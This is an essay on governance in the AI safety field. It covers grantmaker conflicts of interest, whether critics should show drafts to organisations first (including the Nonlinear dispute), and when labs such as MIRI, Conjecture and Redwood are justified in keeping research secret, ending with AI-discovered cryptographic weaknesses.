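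Li compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, because scientists whom reviewers cite may also be better scientists. Some had been cited by permanent members of the committee, who have more influence, and others by temporary members. An appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* shows that the two groups of applicants were of statistically similar quality, so if those cited by permanent members did better, the likely reason was the members' influence rather than the applicants' merit.

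Each additional permanent member with a tie to an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by a few per cent. But committees that included close reviewers also made better use of information, giving the applications that later proved strongest, as measured by citations, a clearer advantage over the weak ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent.

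The net benefit is small, and Li became slightly more cautious about it. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) wrote that the benefits of expertise "tend to dominate" the harms of bias, but in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) said only that they "weakly dominate", meaning they are at least as large. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a well-connected researcher may receive more of them for the same work.

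The 3 per cent also leaves out people who never apply. Li told Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. She told the American Economic Association she worried that a student from a minority or a rural institution might see a field as "clubby" and decide not to enter it.

Closeness can also lower scores. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise and to highly novel proposals.

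The two results are compatible. Boudreau and his colleagues hid the applicants' names, so evaluators couldn't knowingly help a friend, whereas NIH reviewers knew who had applied. Expertise may make reviewers stricter because they notice more flaws, while loyalty to a person or a subfield makes them more generous. Hiding names would then remove some of the favouritism and keep the expertise, but it would also hide the applicant's track record, which is often a funder's main evidence when judging early-stage work.

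Neither study measured friendship, marriage or a seat on a grantee's board. The NIH also bars reviewers with serious conflicts from assessing an application, so Li measured the bias that remained after the NIH had excluded the closest ties. An NIH committee's many members can outvote a colleague who favours an applicant. At Coefficient Giving, the lead investigator usually has to convince only one colleague, so one person's knowledge and favouritism both affect the decision more than they would at the NIH.

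A made-up example shows how much favouritism would cancel the advantage of knowing more. Suppose again that 20 of every 100 projects are good. A distant grantmaker funds 60 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. On merit alone, a close grantmaker would fund 80 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones, but may also fund some of the rest out of friendship.

| Grantmaker | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded | Share of grants that are good |
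|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 12 | 16 | 43% |
| Close, no favouritism | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Close, also funds a tenth of the rest as favours | 16.4 | 15.2 | 52% |
| Close, also funds a fifth of the rest as favours | 16.8 | 22.4 | 43% |

Donors would do better with the close grantmaker than with the distant one until favours went to a fifth of the projects the close grantmaker would otherwise reject. At that point, 15 of the 39 grants would be favours. Outsiders who saw only a list of grants would have no way of noticing even this much favouritism.

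### Whether disclosing a conflict helps

Publishing the ties can make the bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in a jar, using suggestions from advisers who could examine it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers weren't told about this incentive, and about $24 if they were.

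The guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know. Cain and his colleagues thought disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. Advisers who expected the guessers to discount their advice also had a reason to exaggerate more.

Later experiments showed that the effect depends on how people disclose. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel pressure to follow advice they trusted less, because refusing it might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they decided in private or learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who had to disclose were more likely to avoid one, so that they could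 report having none.

A donor reading about a grant is in a similar position to the guesser, because they know little about the project and have little idea how much to discount the grantmaker's account for bias. A colleague who can investigate the project independently has a much better chance of correcting the bias, especially if they can give their opinion in private. A grantmaker who has to publish conflicts can also avoid some of them, by not buying shares in a company or joining a board. But friendships are harder to avoid in a small field, and the experiments don't show that publishing them would improve the grantmaker's judgement.

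Keeping ties secret can also make a funder less trusted. When the Long-Term Future Fund asked for comments on a draft conflict-of-interest policy in 2020, in *Request for Feedback*, one reader said that Open Philanthropy's silence about its conflicts made its work significantly less trustworthy. Without disclosures, the reader had to assume a substantial chance that any given decision was unfairly biased, even for grants that involved no conflict.

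### What funders' policies require

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on internal disclosure. Under its *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each grant investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and others who might benefit from a grant, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do, which may include having the investigator tell the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant.

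Coefficient now generally discourages its staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees. It suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. Open Philanthropy's earlier published summary had no section on serving on boards. The change weakens the argument that a funder's seat on a grantee's board is simply normal oversight, though it doesn't prove that the Redwood seat was a mistake.

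Some foundations are stricter or more open about conflicts of interest. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) bars anyone with a conflict from taking part in the decision. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures* names staff and board members with ties to grantees and records when a board member steps aside. jefftk's *Make CoI Policies Public* (2023) praised that page and urged other funders in the effective altruism movement to publish their full policies, as several large foundations do.

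The Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 draft conflict-of-interest policy combined lenient rules with public disclosure. A fund manager would step aside if the applicant was a current partner or close relative. A manager who lived with an applicant could still vote, but the fund would publish the connection if it made the grant. Several readers thought this was too lax. One suggested that conflicted managers could share what they knew and leave the vote to others, similar to what *COI policies for grantmakers* later recommended.

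The draft's author doubted that this would work. All the managers were part-time, the whole group could spend no more than an hour on each grant, and often only one or two people understood a project well enough to judge it. If those people couldn't vote, the others would either reject a good grant or take their colleague's word for it, so the decision would look independent when it wasn't. The author preferred to let the conflicted manager vote while the fund sought more outside references.

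This was a reasonable argument for a part-time fund with little money for staff. It is weaker for Coefficient, which can hire people, and for the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a full-time team. At a funder with full-time staff, the person with the conflict could write down what they know, and a colleague could check whatever others can confirm and then make the decision.

### Ties to Anthropic

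Coefficient also has ties to Anthropic, whose safety record some of its grantees examine. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, though not through Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company (Fortune, 2025) after leaving Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient's conflict policy bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, but the public summary doesn't name the companies, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is one of them. The policy also covers only staff. Coefficient now raises money from many donors, and if Anthropic's employees become an important source, their interests could matter even if no grantmaker owns Anthropic shares.

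Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, worth about $38 billion at the company's valuation at the time. (Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder.) Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has pointed out that many of Anthropic's employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to potential reviewers.

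METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it has generally been stricter than that. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from employees of frontier developers. The technology site TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. A group could therefore have a reason to go easy on Anthropic even if it knows no one who works there.

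Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Berger denied to Semafor that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", and said it didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. A funder could also turn down PauseAI because it thinks campaigning for a pause won't work. Since funders seldom explain rejections, outsiders can't tell which reason applied.

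### How to settle the question

Coefficient could test whether closeness helps, because its investigators already keep lists of their ties. It could sort several years of past grants into close and distant ones, then ask outside judges to score the results without knowing which were which. Better results per dollar from the close grants would support the insiders, while worse results would give donors good reason to want stricter rules.

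Close grants could do better on average even if the funder favours friends, because grantmakers may know many excellent researchers and also let a few weak friends through. The judges should therefore look separately at grants that only just won approval. If the borderline close grants turned out worse than the borderline distant ones, the funder was probably holding friends to a lower standard. Scoring rejected applicants who found money elsewhere would help show whether the funder had turned down good applicants it didn't know.

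If 70 per cent of one group of grants succeeded and 50 per cent of the other, a study would need about 93 grants in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted 226 public grants a year for Coefficient. At that rate, two years of grants would be enough if about a fifth went to grantees close to the funder, though collecting enough borderline grants to compare on their own would take longer. The Long-Term Future Fund also made enough grants, but its records are sparse, so the borderline cases would be hard to identify.

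It would be hard to keep the judges from knowing who funded the work, because experts in AI safety would recognise much of it. Scientists from other fields would be more neutral but less able to judge its value.

Funders could avoid some of this difficulty with new applications. For a random sample, a grantmaker with close ties to the applicant and one without them could each score the application before discussing it. After two or three years, the funder could compare both sets of scores with what the projects had achieved. If the close grantmakers' scores were higher on average but no better at predicting success, their ties would be producing favouritism without useful knowledge. The extra scoring would take a few hours per application, and the funder could publish the totals without identifying grantees or revealing friendships.

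## Should critics show drafts to the organisation first?

Critics often lack facts that the organisation they are criticising could supply, such as who took part in a grant decision. They can sometimes get these facts by showing the organisation a draft before publishing. Doing so takes time and warns an organisation that may be hostile, and people in the field disagree about whether critics are obliged to do this.

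### How a feedback round works

The critic emails the draft to someone at the organisation and gives the planned publication date, usually about a week later. The email should also explain what the critic will do with a reply. Some critics are willing to revise the text, while others only want to give the organisation time to prepare a response.

The organisation then points out mistakes. The critic checks these, corrects the real ones and may record any remaining disagreement, but keeps control of the text. If the organisation asks for more time, for example because a key person is away, the critic can allow a few more days and refuse any further delay. The organisation posts its reply as soon as the critique appears, so that people can read the two together.

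A moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum knew of several critics who had got stuck in long private exchanges with the people they criticised, and suggested that critics tell the organisation at the start how many replies they will answer. Another writer copies counter-arguments they find unconvincing into boxes in the published text, so that the person criticised can have the last word.

### Why give notice

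In *Run Posts By Orgs*, Kaufman (2023) asked members of the effective altruism community who criticise one of its organisations to show it a draft first by default. He wanted more criticism, including posts that find an organisation completely incompetent. But outsiders often lack important details, and an organisation that gets no warning must either drop other work to reply or reply late. If it replies late, many readers will already have lowered their opinion of it, and most of them will never see the reply.

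Kaufman had seen this happen to Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors. Someone wrote a post about a $1.6 million grant from its climate fund, and many readers could have taken the post for an exposé of corruption. Founders Pledge rushed to reply, and the critic agreed that readers would have drawn the wrong conclusion without the reply. By contrast, a critic of the Happier Lives Institute's estimates shared his draft in advance, and the institute published a detailed response at the same time as the critique.

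Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that he saw "essentially no case against this practice" of showing drafts to the organisation first. He almost always learned something that improved the draft. He also thought the practice saved time on corrections and did less damage to relationships, which made him willing to criticise more often. He didn't offer anyone editorial control or wait indefinitely for an answer.

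But Karnofsky ran one of the largest funders in the field, so the people he criticised had good reason to answer politely. A junior researcher who criticises a possible future employer can't count on the same treatment. Karnofsky also made an exception for outright adversaries, and critics don't always know in advance whether an organisation will behave like one.

### Why critics might refuse

Kaufman's proposal was much more popular on the Effective Altruism Forum than on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers. Within a day it had scored 171 on the Forum and 19 on LessWrong, where people were arguing about it at length.

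One of the strongest objections to showing drafts first came from someone at Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who said nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticising it. People who feel that an organisation has harmed or tricked them may stay silent rather than contact it. The commenter guessed that if contact had been compulsory, two valuable posts would have been about 40 per cent more likely to be abandoned or published a year late. Outsiders can trust an organisation's good reputation only if they would have heard about serious problems, so anything that discourages criticism makes good reputations less reliable.

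Giving an organisation advance notice may keep even critics with nothing to fear from publishing. Kaufman wrote his post in one sitting and knew that a week's wait would sometimes stop him from finishing one. He expected to lose a few good posts this way but still thought giving notice was worthwhile.

Whether notice is worthwhile depends heavily on how many critiques it would prevent. If it prevented 5 of every 100, the other 95 would have to become about 5 per cent more useful to make up for the loss. If it prevented 40, the other 60 would have to become about 67 per cent more useful. Both calculations assume that the lost critiques are of average value, but they may well be more valuable, because people with serious complaints often have the most to fear.

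A custom of giving the organisation notice can also hurt critics who don't follow it, because readers may suspect them of bad faith. Critics who gave no notice because they feared retaliation can't always say so, since admitting the fear may itself provoke retaliation. Readers then can't tell whether a critic was afraid or just careless.

After this discussion Kaufman added an exception for critics who expect retaliation or other bad behaviour, or who have had a bad experience with the organisation and want no further contact. The Lightcone commenter thought this helped a lot but didn't cover people who are unsure how an organisation will react and find contacting it stressful. Kaufman preferred to encourage critics to give notice by having organisations thank them for it. He also liked the idea of a moderator's note on posts whose subject had received no warning, but such a note would single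 out critics who were afraid to give notice as well as those who were careless.

Another LessWrong user asked whether people who praise an organisation should first show their drafts to its biggest critics. Kaufman thought this would be good, but said he wouldn't know who those critics were or whether he could trust them with a draft.

### Earning advance notice

Sarah Levin, commenting on Kaufman's post, argued that it is up to organisations to show they will respond cooperatively. She would show GiveWell a draft because it had answered earlier critics with detailed technical discussion, public thanks and large cash prizes. She wouldn't show one to another organisation that, by her account, had violated a request for confidentiality so it could prepare a hostile public reply. Newcomers don't know these histories, and Levin didn't think anyone should expect them to take the risk.

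Levin's test depends on what organisations have done, so they can make critics more likely to give them advance notice. They could publish an address for drafts, promise not to pass them on, and keep a public list of critiques and replies. But an organisation can break such a promise without meaning to. Another commenter described one that promised confidentiality and then, apparently by mistake, forwarded a draft to the one person the author didn't want to see it.

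The same commenter wanted organisations to talk to critics much earlier. A critic who has already spent 30 hours polishing a post is reluctant to learn a new fact that would change it. METR's early questions to Anthropic exposed a mistake before either side had published. But organisations would have to spend time on some people who make poor criticisms or never publish anything.

Advance notice is also less useful in some cases. A commenter called Jason pointed out that an organisation in the news already has to respond quickly, and that an organisation should be ready to defend an announcement it has just made. Fewer people will care about a critic's reaction eight days later.

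### What happened when critics gave notice

Elizabeth Van Nostrand was wary of giving organisations notice of her posts because she feared they would comment only when a post was nearly finished and take up a lot of her time. When she later wrote a post that mentioned many people and organisations, she contacted 14 of them while it was still a rough draft. Ten had replied by the start of the next day, more than half of those within a few hours. She already had about half the addresses, and the rest took her less than two minutes each to find.

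This is encouraging, but none of her contacts had more than a few paragraphs to check. Even if they had been a random sample, the true rate of quick replies could be anywhere from about 45 to 88 per cent. She also found it hard to say how much the early draft had changed the result. One person became anxious after seeing a paragraph full of unfinished notes, although the finished version was going to be positive.

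Other critics got less help, including Sempere from ALLFED and the Center for AI Policy's director from the five funders he criticised.

Omega showed Redwood its critique before publication and noted some of Redwood's disagreements in the text. It still edited the post four times on the day it appeared. Some of the edits only fixed grammar and links, but Omega also removed one claim after rechecking it with its source. Redwood couldn't have done that check, because only the source knew what they had meant.

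A reader also found that Omega had overlooked Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI when it compared Redwood's funding with that of other nonprofit laboratories. In the comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, one of Omega's authors admitted not having known that OpenAI was once a nonprofit. Redwood had no particular reason to notice this mistake, but it must have known that its own 2022 grant covered 18 months. The inflated comparison with CHAI's budget was still there after the feedback round, so either Redwood didn't notice the error or Omega didn't correct it.

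Omega wished it had also shown the final version to a few people outside Redwood. For its next critique, of Conjecture, it asked both the company and several experienced researchers to comment. Conjecture wanted Omega to rewrite the post as a series of questions and answers, or at least make it more balanced. Omega refused to rewrite it but made the tone more neutral. It also published Conjecture's full response with its own reply, so readers can see that Conjecture rejected the critique and why.

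The extra reviewers didn't prevent an angry reception. In *Omega's Shortform*, one of the authors regretted not explaining why they were writing the series, an omission that seemed obvious afterwards. A feedback round can correct facts and show readers the other side's case, but it won't make people agree about whether a critique is fair.

### The dispute over Nonlinear

The most contested case involves Nonlinear, which helps people start AI safety projects. In September 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed an office run by Lightcone, published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, a long and very critical post that relied heavily on two people who had worked at Nonlinear. He told readers that he had searched for negative information and hadn't tried to be balanced. Nonlinear disputed the post, and many people who took no side on its content argued about how Pace had handled advance notice to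 Nonlinear.

TracingWoodgrains (2023) reports in *Effective Aspersions* that Pace had worked on the investigation for about six months, and told Nonlinear about it less than a week before the planned publication date. He spoke to its founders for three hours, about 60 hours before publication. They said parts of his account were false and asked for a week to gather their evidence. Pace and his colleague Oliver Habryka refused.

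The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a longtime member of the community, saw a draft and warned that it contained errors. Pace corrected some of them. Two hours before publication, Greenberg sent him messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post. By then Nonlinear had threatened to sue for defamation if Pace published without allowing the extra week, but the post appeared on schedule on 7 September.

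Pace had done much of what a feedback round involves. He sent Nonlinear a list of his concerns, and after the call he wrote a summary of Nonlinear's side. One founder called it a "Good summary!", and Pace included it in the post. He later added dated notes, a link to Nonlinear's full reply and a list of three small edits. The dispute is about whether he should have waited for evidence that Nonlinear said it could produce.

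His defenders argued that his sources feared retaliation, and that the danger could grow while Nonlinear knew about the post and the public didn't. They also thought that requests to wait "just" a week add up and discourage people from investigating at all. Habryka saw the threat to sue as intimidation and a reason to publish immediately.

TracingWoodgrains replied that the sources had already been telling people their story for a year. Nonlinear had asked for a fixed delay and said it wasn't trying to stop publication. A threat to sue doesn't make someone's evidence false. Many of the disputed events had only five witnesses, three of whom were the founders, so even a long investigation couldn't check those events properly without them.

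Pace made an uncontroversial mistake when he wrote that Nonlinear had had about seven interns and employees, and that one person had gone through its incubator. According to TracingWoodgrains, it had employed 21 people, including five others from the incubator. The mistake hardly affected Pace's argument, but Nonlinear could have corrected it in one email without learning anything about his sources.

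Nonlinear soon said it disputed 85 claims, but it didn't publish its full reply, *Nonlinear's Evidence*, until 12 December, 96 days after Pace's post. TracingWoodgrains thought this delay was weak evidence that a week would have been too short, because Nonlinear had asked for a week to compile evidence for Pace, which was a different task from answering a whole community in public. Either way, Pace could have promised to read whatever arrived within seven days and then published.

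Waiting another week would probably have been the better choice. By telling Nonlinear about the post, Pace had already accepted some risk to his sources, and the extra week would have added only about 4 per cent to a six-month investigation. A week's delay could still endanger a source, however long the investigation has taken. A critic who expects this problem should ask for documents and basic facts early, before revealing the accusations or setting a date that is hard to change.

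Even people who criticised Pace's process disagreed about what to share. A colleague of Pace's complained that neither of them had seen *Effective Aspersions* in advance, and said he could have disproved at least one or two of its claims. TracingWoodgrains had told the colleague it was coming and let him check a section with new information, but hadn't shown him the rest because most of it came from their public conversations.

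### How journalists handle it

*Effective Aspersions* opens with a hypothetical in which the New York Times investigates effective altruism the way Pace investigated Nonlinear, and suggests that the community would have been furious. In the United States, the Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics tells reporters to seek a response from people they accuse of wrongdoing. Britain's broadcasting code requires broadcasters to give those accused an "appropriate and timely" opportunity to respond to significant allegations.

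Journalists usually meet this duty by sending the subject a list of allegations and a deadline for replying. Most don't share a full draft, since that would reveal the whole argument and invite pressure to change it. A list would suit many AI safety critics too, particularly when a draft's wording might identify a source. But newspapers have editors and sometimes lawyers to check the rest of the article. Omega and Pace had no such staff, so they needed their subjects' corrections more than a newspaper does.

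The law also leaves room for exceptions. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), Britain's highest court counted seeking the other side's comments as one sign of responsible journalism, but said it wouldn't always be necessary. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declined to require newspapers to warn people before publishing details of their private lives, partly because such a rule could deter legitimate reporting. The critics on LessWrong worried that a much weaker rule could have the same effect.

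### When notice helps and what would settle the rest

Forums could collect much of the missing evidence. They could use their records to count how many readers of a critique later open the reply, which would test Kaufman's main argument. They could also privately ask authors whether they gave notice and what changed as a result. Abandoned critiques are harder to study because nobody can see them, but an anonymous survey could ask people whether they had given one up and whether the prospect of contacting the organisation was the reason.

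| Circumstance | Likely effect of notice | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The critique depends on budgets, staff numbers or unpublished work | Helps, because the organisation has the facts | Number of errors corrected before and after publication |
| The organisation has treated earlier critics well | Helps, at little risk | A public record of past critiques and replies |
| The critic is responding to fresh news or an announcement | Helps little, and delay loses readers | Readership of prompt and delayed responses |
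| The critic expects no retaliation but finds contact stressful | Disputed: better accuracy, fewer critiques | An anonymous survey of people who abandoned critiques |
| The organisation asks for more time to produce evidence | Disputed: usually helps if the extension is short and fixed | Corrections gained from an extra week, and how often organisations then ask for more |
| Sources fear retaliation | Can harm them, though early factual questions may be safe | Sources' experiences after notice, collected in confidence by a third party |
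| The organisation has misused an earlier draft | Harms, unless a trusted intermediary can check the facts | Whether it has since kept its promises to other critics |

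## When is keeping research secret justified?

Secrecy is sometimes justified, because some AI research could help people build dangerous systems. But when a critic shows an organisation a draft of their criticism, the organisation may reply that its best work is unpublished. The critic can't check this, and a group that has achieved very little can give the same reply.

### Four reasons for not publishing

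An organisation may withhold research because publishing it could cause harm, because competitors would benefit, because writing it up takes time, or because the research is weak. These reasons call for different amounts of secrecy, so outsiders can usefully ask what the organisation could still share if its stated reason were true.

| Reason | What the organisation could still offer |
|---|---|
| Publication could cause harm | A private reading by one or two trusted experts |
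| Competitors would benefit | A reading by people who don't work for a competitor, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Writing up takes too long | Rough notes |
| The research is weak | A short statement that the project failed |

An organisation that claims to be too busy but won't share its notes probably has another reason as well, which may be a good one. People often have several reasons at once. For example, Sam McCandlish gave both commercial secrecy and danger as reasons for Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report, and an outsider can't tell which reason applied to which passage.

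A laboratory with a sound reason to withhold a few projects can use the same reason to hide many poor ones. Suppose it finishes 20 projects, of which 2 are dangerous, 10 are weak and 8 are worth publishing. If it publishes the 8 and describes the other 12 as sensitive, that description is true of only 2 of them. Outsiders can't assume that all 12 are weak either, because the 2 dangerous projects may be the best work the laboratory has done.

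### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. The year before, it had begun several new lines of research in search of foundations for building AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it.

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gave speed as one reason for keeping research secret. The staff thought they would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to a wide audience. They compared their work to Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into a few equations.

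MIRI also worried about harm, and used two examples from mathematics to explain why it couldn't predict which ideas would be dangerous. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like that, it would want to spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory alone can't recognise a picture of a cat, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An idea like that might help people build more powerful AI long before anyone could make it safe.

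The most unusual reason was that secrecy might improve the research itself. MIRI's researchers noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely. This is plausible, but the evidence came from the researchers' own impressions, and people can feel that they are thinking more freely without producing better research.

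MIRI expected the policy to reduce feedback from other scientists, make recruiting harder, and make it difficult for prospective donors to judge whether its work deserved support. It could accept these drawbacks partly because money had become less of a constraint.

Larks, who was reviewing the field for donors, found the policy "very awkward to deal with". Refusing to fund secret research would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas, but funding anyone who claimed to have important secrets would attract charlatans. Larks also listed less flattering explanations for silence, including that a group had failed to produce anything publishable or enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. Even sincere and intelligent researchers can spend years in isolation on something pointless.

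Larks considered whether large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but added that if MIRI was already doing this, it hadn't said so publicly. Larks also considered funding only people of exceptional moral character, but didn't think the staff of MIRI, or of many other organisations, met that standard. After donating to MIRI for many years, Larks decided not to give in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure. MIRI also had a large budget and about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. Larks gave to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute instead.

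Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, though some colleagues wanted to rescue parts of it. MIRI quoted the same verdict in its next strategy update, in 2024.

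The failure doesn't prove Larks right, because a good bet on ambitious research can easily fail. Larks argued that outsiders couldn't tell whether it was a good bet, and they still couldn't after it failed. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or flaws in the underlying theory. A donor considering MIRI's next project would badly want to know, because poor execution would be a reason to fund someone else, whereas a flawed theory might only be a reason to try another idea.

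Secrecy didn't leave MIRI short of money. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy supplied more than two thirds of the total, so MIRI could afford to lose small donors who shared Larks's doubts. Job applicants had the same problem as those donors. Omega recalled that even before the secrecy policy, people recommended MIRI to newcomers largely because they trusted its staff.

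### Conjecture's policy on dangerous information

Conjecture wanted to keep secrets from its own employees as well as the public. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, covered information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, such as code for training neural networks faster. The policy could even cover the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique for this purpose, because disclosing that fact might draw attention to the technique.

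Conjecture's policy divided projects into three levels. Anyone could discuss a public project, but only particular groups could know about a private one, and only named individuals could know about a secret one. Conjecture justified this with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent, to 4 per cent. A company that tells all its staff everything should therefore expect leaks.

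Conjecture's policy explicitly didn't cover information that would merely embarrass the company. This was sensible because it stopped managers from openly using danger as an excuse to hide bad news. But neither outsiders nor most employees could check whether the company followed the rule.

Making a project secret was much easier than releasing it. Anyone could ask for a new project to start as secret, and the company would normally agree. Moving a secret project to the private level required the consent of every member and of Connor Leahy, the chief executive. Publishing it then required every member's consent again, plus that of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Some research would probably stay secret because one person was nervous. If each member independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a team of three will agree unanimously 73 per cent of the time, but a team of ten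 only 35 per cent.

Omega's main objection was that the policy also limited criticism inside the company. Employees might not know that a large part of Conjecture's research existed, so they couldn't judge its strategy or tell whether it was making AI more dangerous. Only Leahy could see every project. One reader of the policy thought this would be bad for Leahy too, since he couldn't discuss the whole strategy with anyone, and suggested that two people should know all the secrets.

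The policy included some checks. The whole company would discuss the policy every quarter, and another executive would investigate if someone accused Leahy of leaking. People could still criticise the projects they worked on. But these checks were mostly meant to prevent leaks, and they left Leahy as the only person with enough information to say that the company was spending too much on the wrong projects.

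Omega also pointed out that hedge funds and classified research programmes divide up information in much the same way. But a hedge fund's investors can judge it by its returns even if they know nothing about its methods, while a company researching AI safety has no such figure to report. Omega suggested that Conjecture show any dangerous details of its cognitive emulation programme to a small group of trusted researchers.

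### Redwood's unpublished projects

Omega said in 2023 that, as far as it knew, fear of causing harm played no part in Redwood Research's decisions about what to publish, and that it didn't think Redwood's research was dangerous to publish. Redwood left much of its work unpublished mainly because writing takes time and many of its experiments were only meant to help it decide what to do next.

Omega concluded that sharing worthwhile research is usually justified. It accepted that there was little point in polishing results that were still changing quickly, but in its experience, writing up took only about 10 to 20 per cent of the time spent on a project. A team needs some kind of write-up anyway to explain the work to new members and get detailed comments, and posting that version online takes little extra effort.

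By Omega's figures, a laboratory that stopped writing altogether could complete 11 to 25 per cent more projects. For Redwood, which had about ten researchers, that would be like gaining one or two more. Whether that is worth it depends on how much others would learn from the papers. An experiment that only helps Redwood choose between two tools may interest nobody else, but a paper on a failed method could save months for several other groups about to try it. The estimate is only Omega's impression, and a paper that has to satisfy conference reviewers may take much longer than a draft posted online.

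Some of Redwood's leaders may also have feared that publishing weak papers would do more harm than good. Omega had heard that they thought other safety groups' papers contained false claims. Omega agreed that quality mattered, but thought authors could deal with this by stating clearly how uncertain they were.

Redwood also hoped to influence researchers at AI companies through personal contact, so it had less need for a public reputation. Omega answered that even senior employees can't always change a company's direction, as when staff who disagreed with some of OpenAI's decisions left and founded Anthropic. Personal contact also reaches only people Redwood already knows. Published papers can reach machine-learning researchers with different skills, who may find mistakes, build on the work or apply for a job.

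Omega's case for publishing is strong for Redwood because Redwood's work in this period resembled ordinary academic research. It is weaker for MIRI, whose staff thought outsiders often misunderstood even its published papers. Yet MIRI might have benefited more than Redwood from publishing, because researchers whose colleagues share their unusual assumptions are less likely to notice when one of those assumptions is wrong.

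### Weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system then in use, so publishing them put nobody at immediate risk.

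The companies made a different decision about later discoveries. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but urged everyone to move faster to newer standards without these weaknesses.

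The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), both companies appeared to be continuing it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. On this view, a company can keep an attack secret for a while to give people time to protect themselves, but it should still look for other attacks.

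Withholding a dangerous method protects internet users, who could suffer if criminals learned it. A company that hides poor safety test results mainly protects itself, and leaves the people who might be harmed without a warning. Sometimes a test result and a dangerous method are hard to separate, for example if the report explains how to get past a model's safeguards. The company can then publish how often the safeguards failed and leave out the instructions.

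OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar by revealing that the weaknesses existed and what people should do about them. Their decision to withhold the discovery dates is harder to assess. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", which outsiders can't verify without the dates. The dates might help an adversary, for example by showing how quickly AI models can find attacks. But they are also evidence about the companies' conduct, and an independent reviewer could check them without publishing them.

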